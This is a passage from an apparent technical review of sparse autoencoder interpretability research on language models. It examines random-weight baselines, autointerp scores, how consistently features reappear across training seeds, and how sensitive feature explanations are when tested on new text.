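Still, 30% is far more than luck would produce. A scorer that guesses on 100 passages gets more than 70 right only about twice in 100,000 attempts. So some random encoder directions have activation patterns that a scorer can predict from a short explanation. Korznikov and colleagues looked at the highest-scoring features of their baselines and found explanations such as "names of sports teams" and "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines". An SAE with random parts can therefore have features for fairly abstract concepts, but we can't tell from these examples how common such features are, because they were chosen for their high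 scores.

### Why the encoder matters most

Autointerp evaluates a feature only by when it activates, which depends only on the encoder. Chanin could therefore shuffle the decoder directions of a trained SAE without changing its autointerp score.

In Chanin's test the encoder had already learned alongside a normal decoder. In the frozen-decoder SAE it has to learn alongside a random one, which could make its activation patterns worse. To see how, let $\mathbf{r}$ be the part of an activation vector that the other features have not yet reconstructed, and let $\mathbf{d}$ have length 1. Adding the feature with activation $z$ leaves an error of

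$$\|\mathbf{r}-z\mathbf{d}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{r}\|^2 - 2z\,(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}) + z^2 .$$

Setting $z=\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ minimizes the error, reducing it by $(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d})^2$. Training therefore pushes the encoder to activate the feature on tokens where the leftover vector points along $\mathbf{d}$. When $\mathbf{d}$ is random, the encoder has to learn which tokens those are, and they may or may not share a property that an explainer can name.

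A good interpretability score for a frozen-decoder SAE would show that an encoder can learn describable activation patterns even when the decoder's directions are arbitrary. It would not show that a random SAE is as interpretable as a trained one, because the encoder, which produces the patterns, is trained. Only the frozen-encoder SAE tests whether random activation patterns score well, and most of its features did not.

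A summary on the Hugging Face page for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes the baselines as SAEs whose key components are "randomly initialized and never trained", and reports that they match fully trained SAEs on every standard measure. That description fits the frozen decoder and the frozen encoder, but not the soft-frozen decoder, which does train and which produced both the 0.88 for interpretability and the 0.73 for causal editing.

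### An autoencoder with no training at all

Paulo and colleagues had already scored a completely random SAE as a baseline for their own results. They drew 131,072 encoder directions at random, used the same directions for the decoder, and kept the 50 largest activations on each token, roughly as many as in the trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9b. Nothing in this SAE learned anything. The median scores, with the middle half of the features in brackets, were:

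| What the scorer tested | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE, 131,000 features | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| The 32 most active neurons per token | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) |
| Random SAE | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| Random explanations | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |

The random SAE did only slightly better than random explanations and worse than the model's own neurons. Chanin's random-encoder control scored no better than always answering "no".

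These two results look worse for random encoders than the 30% that Korznikov and colleagues found. One plausible reason is that the frozen-encoder SAE still learned its activation thresholds. Activation vectors in language models often share a large common component, and random directions that point along it will have large values on nearly every token. If an SAE simply keeps the 50 largest values, those directions can take up many of the 50 places without providing any information about the text. A learned threshold can correct for the common component. The studies also used different models, explainers and test passages, so the thresholds may not be the main cause.

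All three studies find that, on a trained network, SAEs with trained encoders get much higher autointerp scores than SAEs with random encoders, which score poorly. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs with trained encoders also score well on a random network. Together, these results indicate that the scores depend on whether the encoder has adapted to regularities in the activations, and those regularities can come from the text alone.

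### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after watching a JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starts. After 10%, it explained 82%, and the cosines were still concentrated near 0.8. They suggest that SAEs learn in a "lazy" way, reducing the loss by slightly adjusting random directions instead of finding new ones.

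They support this with a calculation. For a soft-frozen SAE to represent a true feature exactly, at least one of its random starting directions must have a cosine of 0.8 or more with that feature. In $n$ dimensions, the probability that a single random direction does is at most

$$e^{-n\tau^2/2} = e^{-2304\times 0.64/2} \approx 10^{-320},$$

where $\tau=0.8$. Multiplying by 73,728 features makes almost no difference. They conclude that the SAE can't align with meaningful features and must owe its performance to "vanishingly small adjustments".

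The calculation correctly rules out exact alignment, but a direction can be very useful without being exact. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the random start and $\mathbf{t}$ a target at right angles to it, both of length 1. Consider the direction

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{s} + 0.6\,\mathbf{t}.$$

Its length is $\sqrt{0.64+0.36}=1$. Its cosine with the start is 0.8, so the constraint allows it, and its cosine with the target is 0.6. A direction that starts orthogonal to the target can therefore turn about 37 degrees towards it.

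In 2,304 dimensions, a cosine of 0.6 is enormous. The cosine between two random directions averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304}=1/48$, or about 0.02, so 0.6 is about 29 standard deviations from what chance would produce. An SAE also has many directions to choose from. Among 73,728 random starts, the one closest to a given target typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Turning that one as far as the constraint permits gives

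$$0.8\times 0.09 + 0.6\times\sqrt{1-0.09^2} \approx 0.67 .$$

According to the error formula, if the leftover vector lies exactly along the target, adding one feature removes a share of the squared error equal to the squared cosine between the feature and the target. A random direction with a cosine of 0.02 removes 0.04% of the squared error. A soft-frozen direction with a cosine of 0.6 removes 36%, which is 900 times as much, and other features can then correct part of the remaining error.

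The measured reconstructions fit this account. Explained variance was 0.570 with a fully frozen decoder, 0.785 with the soft-frozen decoder and 0.852 with full training. Letting the directions move within the limit therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between the frozen and fully trained decoders, which is hard to call a vanishingly small adjustment. The soft-frozen SAE is better described as a trained SAE with a constrained decoder, and its score of 0.88 shows that the constraint barely affects how well people or models can explain its features.

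The observation about early training could also mean that the SAE had already learned a good deal by then. The cosine was near 0.8 after a tenth of the training, so the directions had already moved about as far as they ever can in the soft-frozen SAE.

### Probing and editing

Korznikov and colleagues also compared the SAEs on two tests that don't involve explanations. Sparse probing measures how well a single feature can classify text, for instance by topic or sentiment. For each concept, they trained a simple classifier on the feature whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. A classifier that guesses at random would score 0.5.

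The trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.721, the frozen decoder 0.692, and the frozen encoder 0.638, which is still well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the frozen encoder's score to the size of the SAE, since among 73,728 random features a few will correlate with almost any concept. This explanation is convincing for probing, which picks the best feature for each concept, but less convincing for autointerp, which scores features drawn at random.

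The trained SAE's lead over the baselines grew when the classifier could use five features (0.849 versus 0.797 for the best baseline). Its lead was also larger at layer 19 with one feature (0.806 versus 0.758). A near-match at one layer with one feature is a weaker result than the abstract implies.

The causal editing test uses RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about things such as cities. A trained mask selects which feature activations on "Paris" to replace with those from "Tokyo". A successful edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

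An edit that does nothing changes no facts, so it gets 0 on the first rate and 1 on the second, for a score of 0.5. At layer 12, the trained SAE scored 0.22 above 0.5, the soft-frozen SAE 0.23, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder only 0.05. The frozen decoder would therefore get most of its score without editing anything, though Korznikov and colleagues describe it as doing surprisingly well.

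At layer 19, every BatchTopK SAE, including the trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.52. On Llama, the trained SAE scored 0.533 and the soft-frozen one 0.519. The baselines match the trained SAE there mainly because none of them edits much. Only the layer-12 comparison is informative about whether SAEs learn causally useful features, and there the two baselines with strictly random parts did clearly worse than the trained SAE.

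The abstract's figures also come from different baselines. Its 0.69 for probing matches the frozen decoder, and its 0.73 for editing matches the soft-frozen one. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The soft-frozen SAE was the best baseline on interpretability and editing, but it scored 0.659 on probing, below the frozen decoder. In the latest version of their paper, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE and comparing the gap on each measure separately.

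### Recovering features that researchers put there

With a real language model, nobody knows the true features, if there are any. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions $\mathbf{f}_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i .$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is a random strength. On average, 20 features were active at once. Each SAE had the right number of features and the right sparsity, and a true feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it. Chance alone would not produce a cosine that high, because the closest of 3,200 random directions in this space would typically have a cosine of about 0.35.

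In one version, all the features were equally common. In the other, frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 300,000, which is closer to the long tail of rare features in real SAEs. The shares of features recovered were:

| SAE design | Equal frequencies | Varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

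BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 67% of the variance in the first version and 71% in the second. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when almost none of its directions are right. This is the paper's most direct evidence against treating an SAE's features as the units of whatever produced the activations, though it applies to some designs far more than others.

The February 2026 abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported that "SAEs recover only 9% of true features" and concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The version on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, attributes the 7–9% to three of four designs and concludes only that current measures can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The evidence supports the ICML version much better.

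Counting features equally also makes the result look worse than it would if common features counted for more. The three weaker designs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. The frequencies are spread evenly over 4.3 powers of ten, so if an SAE recovers exactly the most frequent share $q$ of the features, those features account for about

$$1-10^{-4.3q}$$

of all activations. For $q=0.09$ this is 59%, and for TopK's 43% it is nearly 99%. On a typical sample, then, more than half of the active features are ones that BatchTopK has found. That is little comfort to a researcher looking for a rare concept, but it helps to explain how an SAE can miss 91% of the features and still reconstruct most of the variance.

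The features in the artificial data also interfere heavily with one another. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, and the overlaps from 20 active features add up. An encoder that projected each sample onto the true feature directions would score a few dozen inactive features as high as a typical active one. This interference limits how well any simple encoder can reconstruct the data. It does not explain the failure to find the directions, since TopK found nearly all of them when the frequencies were equal.

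Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial features are independent of one another, which real ones probably aren't. They therefore ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 2026 artificial benchmark with correlated features. They measured the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest learned direction, then averaged over all the true features. With 100 active features per sample, TopK reached 0.825 and the other designs between 0.375 and 0.499, although all four explained at least 84% of the variance.

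Korznikov and colleagues doubt that TopK's success at finding the right features in artificial data extends to real language models. They conclude that this success is an artifact of the artificial data, because at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B the constrained versions of TopK, especially the soft-frozen one, came close to the fully trained version. But a soft-frozen SAE can learn a large part of each direction, so a TopK SAE could find the right directions and still barely beat it on these measures.

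## Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start

The directions of an ordinary SAE also start at random, and training moves them. If a single set of features makes up a network's activations, two SAEs with different starting values should end up with the same set in a different order. If they don't, an explanation may be true of a feature that a second training run would not produce. This problem is separate from noisy scores for a fixed SAE, because the features themselves change.

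### Matching features between two SAEs

The numbering of an SAE's features is arbitrary, so researchers have to work out which features of two SAEs correspond. They usually compare decoder directions by cosine similarity. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature of the first SAE with the most similar feature of the second, and several features may share a partner. One-to-one matching gives every feature a different partner, using the Hungarian algorithm to choose the pairs that maximize the total cosine similarity. Either way, a pair counts as the same feature only if its cosine similarity reaches a threshold, usually 0.7.

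Suppose that features A, B and C of one SAE have these cosines with features P, Q and R of another:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

With nearest-neighbour matching, A matches P, while B and C both match Q. All three cosines are above the 0.7 threshold, so all three features recur. With one-to-one matching, only one of B and C can have Q. The cosines sum to 1.20 if C gets Q and B gets R, but only 0.90 the other way round, so B gets R. Their cosine of 0.40 is below the threshold, so only two of the three features recur. At a threshold of 0.9, only A recurs under either method.

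Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that the two methods agree almost completely on real SAEs. The choice of threshold matters more than the choice of method. A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, since the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.15. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, and each accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length.

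Comparing the activations of matched features on the same text suggests that the threshold is reasonable. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that for features of Pythia-70M that recurred in every run, the median correlation with the best match was 0.90, while the second-best match correlated at 0.03 or less.

Averaging the cosines requires no threshold. Song, Muhamed and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, want papers to report this average alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They obtained an average of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language models and concluded that high consistency is achievable. But an average can hide many failures. If half the features had a cosine of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the mean would be 0.80, but only half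 would pass the threshold.

### How many features recur

The best-known test is by Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched features one-to-one between SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

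By this rule, two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight, so features must differ a great deal in how likely they are to recur. The share without a match fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fit the decline better than one that approaches zero.

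Paulo and Belrose found less overlap when SAEs had more features or more active features per token, and more overlap after longer training. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. These differences help to explain why *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found counterparts for 94% of features between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. It used ReLU SAEs, most of them smaller than Paulo and Belrose's.

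Gerasimov and colleagues measured recurrence for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. For a feature with direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ in one of these SAEs, the reappearance probability is the share of the other 95 that contain a match:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}^{(k)}_j\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

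They call a feature stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable, with relatively few in between. (Another table in their paper gives 45% and 8% for what appears to be the same set-up.) Other designs gave different results on the same layer:

| SAE design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
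| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |

The ReLU SAE had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations worst, so choosing a design for its stability can make reconstruction less accurate. More training improves stability only up to a point. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* warns that, in runs with little compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the decoder directions still hardly resemble those from another seed. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

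Dictionary size affects stability less regularly than the results of Paulo and Belrose suggest. Quadrupling the number of features reduced the share of unstable features from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

Since training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run. Six simple statistics separated stable from unstable features with an AUC of 0.869. The best single predictor was crowding, a feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in where features are placed.

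All three studies of TopK SAEs fixed the order of the training data. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes features easier to match, so retraining with reshuffled data could lower the figures.

### Explanations of features that do not recur

Features that recur across SAEs tend to have better explanations, but some that don't recur have good ones too. Paulo and Belrose scored explanations of features from two of their SAEs, testing each on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. Scores averaged 0.72 and were higher for features that appeared in more SAEs.

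One feature without a good match had the explanation "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and a vague explanation that scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its high score in one SAE and low score in the other, so it shows only that such cases exist. By contrast, two features with a cosine similarity of 0.97 both had explanations about adverbs of frequency, such as "often", with scores of 0.94 and 0.99.

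Gerasimov and colleagues found that the explanations for unstable features were usually about spelling, for example "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". Those for stable features more often described phrases or grammatical roles, such as "the phrase 'so as to' and similar constructions". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. Given only the explanations of 100 features, half of them stable, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 as stable or unstable.

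A perfect detection score was about 4.5 times as common among stable features. The absolute scores are harder to interpret. According to the published description, 12 of the 14 test passages activated the feature, so always answering "yes" would score 0.86. Two numbers may be swapped in that description, but on SAEBench's usual mix of passages, giving the same answer every time still scores about 0.71. Keeping only features that scored above 0.7, as the researchers did before counting words, therefore removes few bad explanations.

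Gerasimov and colleagues also built an SAE from the features that recurred most often across runs and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and scored 0.850 on SAEBench's autointerp test, compared with 0.818 for the ordinary one. That difference is twice the 0.016 threshold implied by Chanin's audit, though it comes from one SAE of each kind.

### Whether unstable features matter to the model

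Unstable features seem to contribute little on average. In GPT-2, they were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones from the reconstruction, but removing the unstable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

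*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a seemingly opposite result. In one layer of GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. The cause is the first principal component, a single direction that contains 97% of the variance in the layer's activations.

A TopK SAE can reconstruct one large direction in many ways. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be that direction and $\mathbf{u}$ any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. To produce $12\mathbf{v}$, an SAE can use one feature along $\mathbf{v}$ with an activation of 12, or two features with activations of 10:

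$$10\,(0.6\mathbf{v}+0.8\mathbf{u}) + 10\,(0.6\mathbf{v}-0.8\mathbf{u}) = 12\mathbf{v}.$$

TopK restricts only the number of active features, so both solutions fit easily within the limit of 64. A second run might use a different $\mathbf{u}$, at right angles to the first. The corresponding features of the two runs would then have a cosine of $0.6^2=0.36$ and count as different. Removing one feature of the pair is also very damaging, because it leaves $6\mathbf{v}-8\mathbf{u}$, which contains a large component that was never in the activations.

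A penalty on the total activation favours the single feature, whose total is 12 instead of 20. Adding such a penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 6% to 95%. Training the SAE on activations without the dominant direction also raised the share, to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. However, only 44% to 68% of all features recurred, so the dominant direction explains the instability of the top-ranked features but not of the rest.

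The two findings are compatible because features like those in the example make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so a random sample rarely includes them. Across whole dictionaries, the more important features were slightly more likely to recur.

### The same space with different features

Two SAEs can disagree about every feature in a region and still agree about the region itself. Suppose that three features of one SAE point along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and that another SAE has the directions

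$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

The features of each SAE are at right angles to one another, and both sets span the same space. But the highest cosine between a feature of one SAE and a feature of the other is $2/3$, so all of the features recur at a threshold of 0.65 and none recur at 0.7.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that this often happens with unstable features. The main directions of the space spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted for other SAEs' unstable features almost as well as for its own. A classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their directions worked about equally well on the other SAEs.

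The shared space is large, however. By a measure called effective rank, the unstable features spread over roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable features. A random space of 500 dimensions would contain 65% of the squared length of an unrelated direction, so some overlap is unavoidable. The classifier is better evidence that unstable features lie in the same places in every run.

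Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show that a shared space can cause the problem. They generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Their SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The learned features for the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true ones poorly, although the SAEs recovered much of the plane itself.

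Song and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect better. They adapt a theorem under which two TopK SAEs must learn the same features, provided that they reconstruct the activations perfectly, that no two sparse combinations of features give the same result, and that the data contain a suitable set of examples. For $F$ features with $k$ active at once, the theorem uses

$$k\binom{F}{k}^2$$

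examples. With 16,384 features and $k=64$, this is more than $10^{360}$. Smaller datasets can be enough in practice, since a TopK SAE nearly recovered 16 artificial features from 50,000 samples, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Real SAEs also reconstruct imperfectly. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* proves that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can meet the same limit on reconstruction error while activating different features. It also proposes small changes to the TopK SAE that improve both stability and reconstruction, so some of the instability is avoidable.

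### What changes with dictionary size

Changing the number of features raises the separate question of whether a feature is a basic unit at all. Leask and colleagues call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. They tested SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on layer 8 of GPT-2.

Larger SAEs contain some features that smaller ones lack. In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in one with 768 features. One of the 657 was active on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of around 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they carried information missing from the smaller SAE.

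Leask and colleagues chose the threshold by this kind of test. Adding features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the smaller SAE, while adding those above 0.7 tended to make it worse by duplicating features it already had. For Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was 0.4, so a cosine similarity of 0.5 could indicate a new feature in one model and a duplicate in another.

Other features split into several. *Towards Monosemanticity* described a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger SAE, this feature became three. One was active on letters, another on digits, and the third on base64 that encoded ordinary text.

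Features can also merge. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine features, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with a single feature. If the "blue" and "square" directions are at right angles and each feature has an activation of 1, their activations add up to 2. A single "blue square" feature reconstructs the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Sparsity training therefore favours the combined feature even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

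To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 smaller components and used an average of four to describe each direction. It decomposed a feature for Albert Einstein into components for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only explanations of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature's explanation from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

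The components explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, leaving much of each feature unexplained. The result is good evidence that many features can be divided, but it doesn't establish that the components are the true basic units. "Albert Einstein" may correctly describe where the feature is active, even if another SAE represents the same information with several broader features.

### Artifacts or samples from a larger set

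A feature that does not recur may be an artifact of the random start, with no counterpart in the network. Alternatively, the network may have more real features than an SAE has room for, so each training run finds a different selection. Paulo and Belrose lean towards the second explanation. They say that a single run probably misses many interpretable features, though they doubt that any one list is complete or universal.

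Good explanations can't decide the matter, because features from random networks have them too. Three other observations would be more informative:

| Test | Expected for an artifact | Expected for a real feature |
|---|---|---|
| Train many more SAEs | It never recurs | It eventually recurs |
| Add it to an SAE that lacks it | Reconstruction does not improve | Reconstruction improves where it is active |
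| Train on data with known features | It matches none of them | It matches one of them |

Nine runs are too few for the first test. Suppose each SAE learns a random 16,384 of about 330,000 real features, so that each feature has a 5% chance of appearing in a given run. With nine runs, a real feature found in one SAE would be missing from the other eight 66% of the time. With 96 runs, it would be missing from the other 95 less than 1% of the time. Failure to recur in 96 runs is therefore much stronger evidence that a feature is an artifact, unless there are many millions of real features.

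For the second test, Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from the features that recurred least. After brief training, it reconstructed activations worse than an SAE trained from random weights for just as long. This favours the artifact view, but a dictionary of only rare features might perform badly even if all of them were real. Adding the features one at a time to another SAE, as Leask and colleagues did with SAEs of different sizes, would avoid this problem.

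The third test uses artificial data with 20 features in a plane, and its result does not fully fit either view. The SAE learned mixtures of the true features, so a feature that does not recur after retraining can contain real information without matching any single true feature.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed across a wide range of thresholds, although the features could still get high detection scores. Recurrence therefore distinguished trained networks from random ones where autointerp did not. But GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had 16,384 features, so two runs could learn features for different tokens and both have correct explanations.

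## Testing explanations on new and altered text

A feature can recur in every training run and have a high-scoring explanation, yet be inactive on most of the text that the explanation describes. Most scoring would miss this because it checks the explanation against passages that activate the feature. Researchers seldom gather text that fits the explanation and test whether the feature activates on it.

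Suppose that a feature has the explanation "deadlines" and that somebody has checked 100,000 passages by hand:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a deadline | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |
| Mentions no deadline | 10 | 98,990 | 99,000 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

A scorer that recognises every deadline accepts 190 of the 200 activating passages and rejects 99.2% of the silent ones, for a detection score of 0.97. The explanation looks precise. But the feature is active on only 190 of the 1,000 passages that mention a deadline, so its sensitivity to deadlines is 19%. Bayes' rule connects the two shares:

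$$P(\text{active}\mid\text{fits}) = \frac{P(\text{fits}\mid\text{active})\,P(\text{active})}{P(\text{fits})} = \frac{0.95\times 0.002}{0.01} = 0.19 .$$

A detection test estimates the 0.95 but not how common deadlines are. The test passages where the feature is inactive give little help in estimating how common they are, because ten random ones will include no deadline 92% of the time.

An older result on neurons shows how activating passages can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons of BERT, an early language model. Within one collection of text, these sentences often seemed to share a simple concept, but another collection suggested a different concept for the same neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to each collection covering only a narrow range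 of possible English sentences.

### New text without an explanation

One way to test an explanation is to have a language model write passages that fit it and count how many activate the feature. EleutherAI warns that this test can miss part of what a feature does. For example, if a feature activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the model might write only sentences with "don't". The test also can't distinguish a bad explanation from a bad feature, since either could keep the feature from activating.

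In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) therefore removed the explanation from the test. They collected activating passages from 2 million tokens of text and kept only the activating token and ten tokens on either side. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen of these snippets, with the activating tokens marked, and had it write ten new texts with the traits the snippets shared. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically written explanation to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues attributed this to explanations that were too general.

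The first test used an SAE with about a million features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Most features had high sensitivity. Sensitivity correlated at only 0.24 with the SAEBench autointerp score, so the two measure largely different things. Of the 1,347 features with an autointerp score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

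Only 6% of the features (82 of 1,347) scored 0.5 or less, though Tian and colleagues say that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity. Some of the 82 may be better than they look, because each was tested on only ten texts, and a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. Luck can't explain the 23 that scored 0.2 or less, because even a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score that low only about once in 600 tests.

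A low score could also mean that the new text was poor. To check this, annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated, whereas all 16 texts written for other features seemed weakly related or unrelated. One of the researchers helped with the ratings, but the result is fairly convincing because the ratings were blinded.

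A feature may activate differently on texts that look the same to a person. For example, it could be active on "watermelon" only in certain sentences, for a reason that no annotator notices. The explanation "watermelon" would then be wrong about much of the text it covers, even though the feature would not be faulty.

Some failures come from the test itself. In about 30% of the generated texts, the word meant to activate the feature had five or fewer tokens before it, and these texts failed more often. Eight of the features with high autointerp scores had a sensitivity of zero, and for three, the generated passages may have begun too abruptly to activate the feature.

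Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity. Across 29 SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The share of new texts that failed to activate the features roughly doubled, from about 7% to 14%. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues corrected for how often features are active, and it also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven designs, including Matryoshka SAEs.

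These averages leave out many features. Tian and colleagues dropped every feature that was active on fewer than 90% of its own shortened examples, because its inactivity on new text could be due to the missing context. That excluded 51% of the features they had examples for in the smallest SAEs and 79% in the largest. The 0.85 to 0.87 therefore describes about a fifth of the features in the largest SAEs, probably the simpler ones. Other cut-offs gave the same trend.

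One possible cause is feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra. Sparsity training favours representing an algebra passage with the algebra feature alone, for the same reason that it favours a single "blue square" feature. The mathematics feature then doesn't activate on algebra. The passages that do activate it are all about mathematics, so the explanation "mathematics" scores well even though it wrongly implies that the feature activates on algebra. A larger SAE has room for a greater number of specific features like the algebra one. Tian and colleagues treat absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity but do not estimate how much of the decline it causes.

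### Paraphrases and the cutoff in TopK autoencoders

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose that the way TopK SAEs choose their active features is another cause. For their test text, they had GPT-4o reword passages without changing the meaning, and they reviewed every pair. They define a feature's sensitivity as the chance that it stays active when the wording changes.

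They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$, the number of features that the SAE may activate at once. Features active on more than half of all tokens almost always survived a paraphrase. Those active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, which Huang and colleagues call rare, often did not:

| What varied | Values | Sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|---|
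| $k$ | 32 / 64 / 128 | 0.645 / 0.591 / 0.497 |
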